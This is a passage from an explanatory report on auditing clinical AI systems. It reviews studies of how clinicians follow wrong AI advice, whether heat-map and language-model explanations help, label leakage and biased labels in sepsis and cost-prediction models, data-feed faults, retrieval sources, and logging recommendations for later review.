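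A clinician can also read an image correctly but follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding how to manage the patient, an error that a study scoring only image reading would miss. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where a trainee had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, the trainee changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

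### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Two large experiments from before 2025 tested whether saliency heat maps change how clinicians use a model's advice. Their findings appear to conflict, though less than the headline results suggest.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw a score from the same model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on images with lesions and accuracy on images without them, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with both.

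The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the share of healthy images they correctly cleared must have risen from about 68% to 77%. The radiologists with heat maps followed correct advice more often (82.1%, against 72.4%) but overruled wrong advice less often (50.8%, against 57.7%). The model's performance figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, so the second difference could easily be due to chance, and it isn't evidence that the heat maps helped anyone catch an error. These results resemble those of the merely persuasive explanation, which also raises accuracy when the system is right 90% of the time.

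Senoner and colleagues ran the same experiment with 48 factory workers who inspected circuit boards at Siemens. Workers overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions with a heat map and 86.4% without one. Heat maps also led them to follow correct predictions more often, which was the only one of these two improvements found in the medical experiment.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested wrong advice more directly by building models that were systematically wrong. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

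| Condition | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. It does show that heat maps are not a reliable safeguard. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia when the biased model's maps highlighted low bone density, outside the lungs, as the reason for the diagnosis, which is about as clear a sign of error as a heat map can show.

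A smaller experiment found that explanations helped little even with ordinary advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from the map was not significant.

### Explanations written by language models

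More recent experiments test written explanations, which can describe what a model supposedly detected as well as where. The most informative is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

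The chain-of-thought group was the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI, 7.2 points over the group that saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points over the group that saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise errors.

Their figures for wrong advice don't support that conclusion well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. The chain of thought did clearly better only than the list, whose first diagnosis radiologists followed 80.0% of the time in such cases. There were also only 20 cases, so each rate is based on a few wrong answers, which weren't the same in every format.

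GPT-4's advice was itself more accurate when it wrote out a chain of thought (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave the plain output (75%), so some of the 7.2-point advantage may come from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues controlled for this in a regression, and the chain of thought still had an advantage. They also compared the groups on only the cases where the advice and the explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain output, and the chain of thought had no significant effect. The percentages imply that only eight cases were left. Accuracy that high suggests that the advice was right in nearly all of them, so this comparison provides little evidence about wrong advice.

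Radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the explanation was sound. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a chain of thought, they followed the diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was incorrect. This may be because radiologists who recognise the right diagnosis don't need the reasoning, or because the mere presence of reasoning reassured them.

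*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for natural-language explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

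### Deliberately faulty explanations

In most experiments, the explanation changes along with the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead reports an experiment that kept the advice the same and deliberately altered the explanation.

One neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a method related to SHAP lists the inputs and pairs of inputs that most affected each dose. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first on their own, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. The average difference between their doses and an expert panel's fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 with the recommendation, and to 0.89 when the explanation was added. The second drop was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence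 rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 on a ten-point scale. They saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

For ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that one input's contribution appeared next to another input's name. The shuffled explanations helped clinicians less and in some cases made them do worse, with the largest effect on those with one to three years of experience.

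This shows that a bad explanation can keep clinicians from benefiting from advice that would otherwise have helped. It doesn't show whether a good explanation helps them catch bad advice, because the recommended doses were the model's normal ones. The measure of benefit also combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after noticing that the explanation made no sense would have lowered the score.

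Experts had found some of the original explanations medically implausible, so the developers produced the good explanations by adding constraints that pushed them towards established medical knowledge. The share of items that experts judged correct in every respect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the model had lowered a dose for a bad reason, the improved explanation could hide that reason when the original might have shown it to the clinician.

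### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between the factory and the hospital is whether a person can check the explanation. A worker shown a highlighted spot on a circuit board can see whether a component is missing. A radiologist shown a highlighted shadow on an X-ray often still has to answer the original question of whether it is a lesion.

Explanations that list the findings behind an alert are more useful for catching faulty inputs than for catching a faulty model. In the hypothetical sepsis alert, the explanation lists high lactate and low blood pressure. If the laboratory has mixed up two blood samples, a doctor surprised by the high lactate can repeat the test. But if the model overestimates the risk because its training records contained too many mistaken diagnoses of sepsis, the explanation lists the same two findings. Both are true of the patient, so checking them doesn't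 reveal the model's error.

A list of possible diagnoses is also hard to check because it may narrow what doctors consider, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest. They cite research on diagrams of possible faults, in which a longer list seemed more complete to people and made them less likely to think of what it left out.

Expert clinicians can check advice against their own knowledge. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments on skin diseases in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The insulin and aneurysm studies fit this pattern. However, the mammogram experiment showed that even being very experienced does not guarantee that radiologists will resist wrong advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown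 and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, mentions one in which experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

Checking also takes time. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had AI, because they relied on it to compensate. This reliance is dangerous when the advice is wrong. In the lung-lesion experiment, radiologists spent a little over ten seconds on each image with or without a heat map, so those who had one apparently didn't use it to take a slower second look.

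The results also depend on how often the system is wrong. Advice was right about 90% of the time in the lung-lesion experiment and in most cases in Spitzer and colleagues' study, so anything that made clinicians follow more of it was likely to raise their accuracy. But in the Massachusetts hospitals that tested Epic's second sepsis model, only 14.5% of flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. If an explanation made clinicians there 10 percentage points more likely to act on any alert, they would act on about 1.5 more true alerts and 8.5 more false ones for every 100 alerts. This might be worthwhile if acting means a quick examination, since a missed case of sepsis can be fatal, but less so if it means giving antibiotics. A gain in accuracy on X-rays is therefore weak evidence of what the same explanation would do on a ward.

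Clinicians may not learn a system's error rate just by using it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, although its experiments simplified the task to giving or withholding a treatment. Participants did not know whether anyone had validated the system, and according to the paper, they probably assumed someone had.

### What reviews of user studies found

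The reviews also found mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to perform badly when the AI's advice was wrong. Two of those three were among the five that found an overall improvement, so a hospital that read only their overall results would miss this harm.

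Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people working unaided, but only slightly better than people given AI advice without explanations. Comparing explained advice with no advice therefore overstates the benefit of explanations, because much of the improvement comes from the advice itself.

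Few studies measure whether clinicians rely on advice at the right times. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 explicitly measured trust. Of those, 41 relied mainly on participants' own reports. Fifty-three studies included explanations or displays of uncertainty. Many of these reported better accuracy or understanding, but 22 found that the format mattered; some formats increased clinicians' mental effort or encouraged too much reliance.

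Study quality is also a problem. The imaging review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and the 118 participants in one of those eight were not experts. Jackson and colleagues rejected 222 papers for having fewer than 30 decision-makers. The same rule would also exclude the insulin study and the experiment by Chu and colleagues.

Many developers never test their explanations on users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on health applications and included 82. Of the rest, 84 contained no user study, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 19 used a simulated AI instead of a real model. Simulation lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues did, but it can't show what explanations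 a real model produces when it is wrong.

### Judging first and other remedies

Clinicians may follow wrong advice because they see it before they have formed an opinion, but there is only weak evidence that asking for their own judgement first helps. Jackson and colleagues found one study that tested the order, and clinicians in it performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. This may be because early advice brings up possibilities that a doctor would otherwise have missed.

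*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) tested several ways of delaying advice on a task outside medicine, in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. None significantly improved overall accuracy. When participants could ask for advice, those who didn't ask weren't misled when the AI was wrong, but they made more mistakes when it was right. Those who asked were unsure and followed the advice more readily, whether or not it was correct.

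Judging first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people must think before accepting advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research in which such designs reduced over-reliance but made the software less pleasant to use. On a ward where six of every seven alerts are false, clinicians would probably resent having to justify each dismissal. A hospital could reserve the extra step for decisions that are hard to reverse.

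Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Showing how certain the system is may help. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which this improved diagnosis overall but made it worse when the system expressed high certainty.

All these remedies also depend on clinicians being able to judge a case without help. Sánchez reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so something else that changed between them may explain the decline. If routine use of AI did cause it, such use weakens the independent judgement that clinicians need to recognise the AI's mistakes.

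## Auditing what goes into the system

Wrong inputs are often the easiest errors to correct, because a clinician who doubts an alert can repeat a blood test but can't retrain the model. An input audit systematically checks, at four levels, whether the data used to build or run a system are correct, timely, relevant and representative.

| Level | What to check | Who can usually check it |
|---|---|---|
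| Training data and outcome label | Do the past patients resemble the hospital's own? Does the label record what the system is supposed to predict? | The developer |
| Choice and timing of variables | Is there a medical reason to use each variable? Would its value already be in the record when the model makes its prediction? | The developer, or a hospital that has the full list of variables |
| Live data feed | Do values arrive with the right codes, units and times? Has the share of missing values changed? | The hospital's technical staff |
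| This patient's values | Is each value recent and plausible, and does it belong to this patient? | The clinician |

The outcome label in each training record marks whether the patient had the condition. A hospital that buys a model often can't see the training records or their labels, so it depends on what the vendor discloses. Regulators require some of these disclosures.

### An old lactate result

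Suppose the hypothetical sepsis alert appears for a patient with low blood pressure. The record also contains a high lactate, so the model estimates a risk of 40%. But the lactate result is from a sample taken ten hours ago, and the patient's level has since returned to normal. With the current value, the model would estimate a risk of 10% and there would be no alert.

SHAP attributes 20 points of the estimate to lactate and 15 to blood pressure, just as it would for a patient who really had both findings. The attribution is correct because the model did receive a high lactate. The alert is still wrong, and a better explanation method would not reveal the error. If the screen also shows how old the lactate result is, the doctor has a reason to repeat the test before starting antibiotics.

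A fixed limit on the age of results would not solve the problem. The earlier pair of rules, which together treat any lactate result more than six hours old as normal, would give this patient the correct risk of 10%, but they would also give 10% to a patient whose lactate is still high, and only a new blood test can distinguish the two patients.

The model's formula shows which results most need checking. If a patient's blood pressure is low, a wrong lactate value changes the risk by 30 percentage points, which is enough to create or cancel an alert. If blood pressure is normal, the risk is 5% or 15%, and no alert appears either way. A hospital that can't recheck every result should therefore start with patients who have low blood pressure. Identifying these patients as the priority requires some knowledge of how the model combines its inputs, so a readable model is easier to audit.

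### Correct values and a false relation

A model can also make a wrong prediction from accurate patient data. Suppose the hospital retrains the alert on its own records. Its doctors have always immediately treated patients who have both high lactate and low blood pressure, and many of these patients recovered before they met the formal criteria for sepsis. The records count them as patients without sepsis, so the model learns to predict a risk of only 12% for the combination, much as the pneumonia models learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. The alert therefore doesn't appear for a new patient with both findings, even if they were measured minutes ago.

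Checking this patient's values reveals no problem, but an explanation could. A counterfactual explanation would show that the model would estimate a higher risk, 15%, if the patient's blood pressure were normal. The model has therefore learned that low blood pressure makes a patient with high lactate safer, which any doctor would recognise as false. This error is not visible in the SHAP values, which are 6 points for lactate and 1 for blood pressure, because the 1 is the average of a 5-point rise and a 3-point fall. Someone would also have to request the explanation, because this patient triggers no alert and an explanation shown only with alerts would never reach the doctor.

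| Error | Does an input audit reveal it? | Does an explanation of the output reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lactate result is old or belongs to another patient | Yes, from the sample's time and label | No, but it shows which value to check |
| A changed code keeps lactate results from reaching the model | Yes, from a rise in missing values | Rarely, because the alerts simply stop |
| The label measures the wrong thing | Yes, from a comparison with a better measure | No |
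| A variable gives away the answer | Yes, from the time it entered the record | Sometimes, if the variable ranks highly and someone sees the problem |
| The model learned a false relation | Only if someone asks how treatment or other practices shaped the records | Sometimes, if the relation looks odd |
| An image contains information that nobody listed | No | Rarely |

### Health cost as a label for need

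Label errors can affect every patient, and an accuracy test that uses the same label will not detect them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that similar tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

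Cost rises with illness, but it also depends on access to care. In the study's sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested for this by comparing patients with the same score. If the score measures need equally well for both groups, then

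E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White]

where *R* is the risk score and *H* is a measure of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses. The two sides were not equal. At the 97th percentile of the score, above which the health system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

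SHAP would not have exposed the problem. It could have correctly identified which of a patient's insurance claims raised the predicted cost, and each claim might have looked like a sensible sign of illness. More representative data would not have been enough either. *Essentials for AI Research in Cardiology* (Jaltotage and Dwivedi, 2024) recommends training on diverse populations and testing performance separately in minority groups, but notes that this algorithm was biased despite its rich and diverse data.

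### What counts as sepsis, and from when

The label used to train Epic's first sepsis model had two faults, according to Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who evaluated it. The developers counted every case that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. They also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model learned to predict the cases that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them, although an alert could most help the patients whose sepsis clinicians miss.

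Billing codes are a weak label for other conditions too. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) explains that coders usually assign them after the patient has gone home, and that a code sometimes stands for a condition that doctors only considered. Where a laboratory test defines the condition, an auditor can check the codes against the test results. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* does this for seven conditions, including acute kidney injury and low blood sugar. It treats the laboratory result as correct and calculates the sensitivity and specificity of the codes.

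The meaning of a label can also change after training. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that the calibration of models for delirium and sepsis shifted over time. The labels for both models came from discharge codes, while the label for a kidney injury model came from laboratory values. The paper suggests that changes in coding policy may explain the difference, but does not test this.

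No single laboratory test defines sepsis, so researchers use formal criteria such as Sepsis-3, which combines signs of organ damage with evidence that doctors suspected an infection. These criteria can put the start of sepsis too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that predicted the label three hours in advance could therefore still alert staff four hours after these clinicians would have begun treatment. Clinicians may act sooner on a written case than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

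### Sepsis models that relied on clinicians' suspicions

An input can be accurate and medically relevant but arrive too late to help. For example, Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed them.

The first large outside evaluation came from the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations and reported an AUROC of 0.63 for the model. The model issued alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, only 7% of all sepsis cases.

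In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested how much the model's performance depended on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician might suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They took the model's highest score from each hospitalisation and varied the cutoff time after which they excluded scores.

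| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model's predictions of who would develop it were slightly worse than guessing (AUROC 0.47).

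Part of the fall occurs because less information is available earlier in a stay. The sepsis patients had a median of 22 orders for tests and drugs in their records at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's fall reflects how much harder early prediction is, the remaining 0.06 or so of the fall in Epic's model would be due to its reliance on clinicians' orders. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

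Leaving out treatments doesn't remove the problem completely, because doctors also choose which tests to order. In Kamran and colleagues' data, a lactate test was the first sign of suspicion in 47% of the sepsis cases. The hypothetical alert can't appear until someone has ordered a lactate test and the result is high. If doctors order the test only when they already suspect sepsis, the alert will mostly reflect that suspicion.

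Epic's second model does much better. Wong and colleagues write that it addresses earlier concerns about the method, including the use of antibiotics as predictors. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the model's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 at the four health systems, only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than when they counted scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. Among patients it correctly flagged, the median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. At Oregon Health & Science University, however, the lead was roughly zero for at least a quarter of these patients.

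These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. They use one score per hospital stay, and Tuttle and colleagues found that the same model looks much worse when every prediction is counted. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 label requires. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new model. The label also leaves out patients with untreated sepsis.

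### Leakage from billing codes

In extreme cases, an input that becomes available too late reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital using only the billing codes from the same admission. The data covered 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. All three models had an AUROC of about 0.97, better than published models that also used many other parts of the record.

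The hospital finalises diagnosis codes after discharge. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the most influential in the models, but such codes are nearly useless for a prediction on the day of admission because many of the events they describe have not happened yet. Some leaks are harder to recognise. A code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in one of the models, and Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable.

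They also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on this database and its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs, although the documentation for both databases warns against it. They did not retrain those 37 models without the codes, so the review does not measure how much the codes inflated each result.

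Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction before choosing any variables. For each variable, developers should then use the time at which the record system stored the value, because other times can mislead. For example, some codes carry a flag that the condition was present on admission, but coders add the flag after assigning the code. The researchers would also like every published model to come with a short statement of when each type of input becomes available.

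Checking times is not always enough, because leakage can also come from how researchers select the data. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a dataset that follows patients with sepsis only until sepsis begins, but follows everyone else until they go home. A model can then learn that a long time since admission means no sepsis. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) describes leakage from the label itself. Some public datasets for autism screening label each person by their score on a questionnaire, and many models take the answers to the same questionnaire as inputs, so they only have to learn how to add up the score.

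### Leakage from clinical notes

Clinical notes written before the prediction cutoff can still reveal the outcome. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery. They had records of 1,956 operations, and 438 of the patients went home the next day. The researchers filtered the notes by date, but phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" remained, so the model could use the surgeon's own prediction.

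Here an explanation helped audit the inputs. SHAP showed that words such as "discharge" and "dc" were among the strongest influences on the model. Cho and colleagues masked the influential words that also appeared on a list of discharge terms, then retrained the model.

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity for next-day discharge | 68% | 57% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 66% |
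| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so the new model's lower score means its probabilities were closer to the actual outcomes, even though it ranked patients slightly less well. The researchers didn't mask random words as a control, so the improvement may have little to do with the words chosen using SHAP. Some of the masked language was also legitimate, since a surgeon's plan is real information if it is in the record when the model runs. That information adds little for a surgeon, but a bed manager who hasn't read the notes might find it useful.

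The date filter may itself contain a leak. For patients who went home the day after surgery, it kept only notes from the day of surgery. For those who stayed longer, it removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, which could leave notes from the second or third day after surgery. Such a note would show that the patient had stayed longer. Elsewhere, Cho and colleagues describe the inputs as notes from the day of surgery only, so it is unclear whether this happened. Even if it did not, a filter that depends on the discharge date is a warning sign, because nobody knows that date when the model makes its prediction.

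The same team reports a more dramatic result in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), which combines notes with other data. Before masking, one model correctly identified 51 of 70 next-day discharges. After masking, it identified none at the usual 50% threshold. But next-day discharges made up 22% of the patients in the first test and, judging by the published figures, only about 4% in the second. Predicted probabilities tend to be lower for rarer outcomes, so the masking may not have caused the drop.

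### Faults in the live data feed

A model with a sound label and well-timed variables can still fail if the hospital's systems send it the wrong data. Laboratories report lactate in mmol/L or mg/dL, and a normal value of 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. Suppose a laboratory switches from mmol/L to mg/dL and nobody tells the team that runs the invented alert, so every lactate appears high. In the group of 100 patients used earlier, 10 have both low blood pressure and high lactate, and 10 have only low blood pressure. All 20 would now get an estimate of 40%, and the number of alerts would double. If lactate results stopped arriving and the software treated missing results as normal, there would be no alerts.

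Both faults are obvious in a daily count of alerts or a chart of average lactate, but much less so at one patient's bedside. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, an amiodarone alert failed for three years after a drug code changed, and this kind of monitoring could have caught the failure.

Delays in the input data matter as well as errors. Epic's second model needs a complete blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and some hospitals run the test faster than others. In Wong and colleagues' study, the share of patients with sepsis who met the criteria in that hour without a blood count result was about three times as high at Michigan as at Emory. The accuracy figures exclude these patients, so a hospital with a slow laboratory should expect the model to help fewer of its patients than the model's AUROC suggests. Before buying the model, a hospital can check how long its blood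 counts take to reach the record.

### Retrieved documents as inputs

Many systems based on language models search a collection of guidelines and papers before answering, and add the passages they find to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. These passages are inputs like any laboratory value, and can be out of date or irrelevant to the patient.

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a design that makes such checks possible. Each document in the collection is labelled with its authors, date, type and a grade for the strength of its evidence. When the system uses a guideline on giving fluids, for example, it records the exact section and version. The answer links each point to a numbered source, and a log keeps the question, the retrieved passages and the steps that followed. The design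 also flags studies with large demographic gaps in their patients.

This proposal has no prototype or measurements. Its most ambitious requirement is that the model reason only from the retrieved sources. Instructions alone can't guarantee this, because the model also learned a great deal of medicine in training. Deleting a passage, as in the tests for written reasoning, or replacing it with one that recommends the opposite can show whether it influenced an answer.

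Even a genuine, current source may not support the claim attached to it. Suppose a system advises antibiotics within an hour for a patient with suspected sepsis who isn't in shock, and cites a guideline that recommends this only for patients in shock. The link works and the topic is right, but the guideline doesn't support the advice. To detect such errors, a reviewer has to split the answer into separate claims and compare each with the cited passage.

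The result depends on whether the reviewer counts supported claims or fully supported answers. If each answer contains five claims, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, only about 59% of answers will be fully supported. A doctor who acts on the whole answer needs to know the 59% figure, though a vendor could truthfully advertise 90%.

Clinicians' opinions don't provide either figure. Alu and Oluwadare cite an evaluation of OpenEvidence, a system that answers doctors' questions with references, in which physicians rated its recommendations as clear, relevant and well supported. The physicians also said that seeing official guidelines made them more confident. As with other explanations, this confidence helps patients only if doctors are less confident when the answer is wrong, and doctors can feel reassured by a reference they never open.

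### What a list of inputs leaves out

A complete and accurate list of inputs does not show how a model combines them, so nobody can predict from the list how a new threshold will change the number of patients flagged. The invented alert and the additive model with the same SHAP values (20 points for lactate and 15 for blood pressure) use the same two inputs, and at a threshold of 30% they flag only patients with both findings. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 18% to catch more cases, the invented alert still flags 10 of every 100 patients, but the additive model flags 40, because it gives 25% to patients with only high lactate and 20% to those with only low blood pressure.

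A list of inputs can also be incomplete without its author knowing. The admissions program at St George's inferred ethnicity from surnames, which a careful reader of the list might have guessed, but medical images can reveal information that even experts can't see. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot reliably do. For Black patients, the AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99, and it was at least 0.96 when models were tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

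None of the simple explanations tested accounts for the networks' ability to predict race from images. Body mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55), and the patients' diseases did only slightly better (0.57 to 0.61). When information about bone density was removed, the networks' AUROC was still 0.94 or above. They could also predict race from cropped and noisy images, so blurring or cutting out part of the image is unlikely to prevent it.

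Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained only to detect disease, kept its existing layers fixed, and trained a new final layer to predict race from their output. The AUROC was 0.86, so the network had picked up information about race without being trained to. This does not show that it used the information to diagnose disease. But if it did, and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays could not tell. A saliency map would be little help, because it shows only which parts of an image influenced the output.

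A hospital can compare a model's errors between groups of patients without knowing what the model has inferred. Wong and colleagues did this for Epic's second model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance was closely related to how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major differences beyond that. However, this kind of test requires a sound label. An algorithm that predicts cost could pass by being equally accurate about the costs of Black and White patients, while underestimating how ill the Black patients are.

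## Reconstructing and re-running a recommendation

Questions about a recommendation often come up weeks later, after a death or a complaint, when nobody remembers what was on the screen. The recommendation is auditable if someone who had no part in it can find the inputs as they stood at the time, the exact versions of the model and the rules around it, what the software displayed, and what the clinician did next. That person must also be able to re-run the case with one thing changed.

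Suppose the sepsis alert appeared at 14:00 for a patient with low blood pressure and a high lactate. An hour later, the laboratory discovered that it had mixed up two samples, and it corrected the lactate to normal. A reviewer who opens the record a month later finds a normal lactate, runs the model and gets a sepsis risk of 10%, so the alert looks like a software fault. If the hospital stored the values the model received, the reviewer can run the model on those instead and get the 40% the clinician saw. Changing only the lactate to normal then lowers the risk to 10% and cancels the alert, which shows that the laboratory's mistake caused the alert.

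Without a log, reviewers have to work out from the patient's record what staff could have known and when. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) used a language model to split the written account of each hospital stay into single events, each with a word-for-word quotation and the day the information became available. An event with uncertain timing gets the latest plausible day, so a mistake gives the system under test information too late rather than too early. The system then works through the case day by day, and reviewers can judge its intermediate decisions as well as its final diagnosis. This is useful for testing a new system on old cases, but whole days are too coarse for the sepsis alert, where the correction came after an hour.

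### What the log has to hold

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard for creating a nine-field record every time a model runs.

| Field | What it holds | Example for the invented alert |
|---|---|---|
| Header | An event number and the times at which the software retrieved the inputs and ran the model | Inputs retrieved at 13:59, model run at 14:00 |
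| Model | The exact version, with links to its documentation | Version 2.1 |
| User | The person or program that started the run | A scheduled job |
| Target | The patient | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | The values, or references to them | High lactate, low blood pressure |
| Internal artifacts | Retrieved documents, reasoning text or attribution scores | SHAP values of 20 and 15 |
| Outputs | What people saw | An alert showing a 40% risk |
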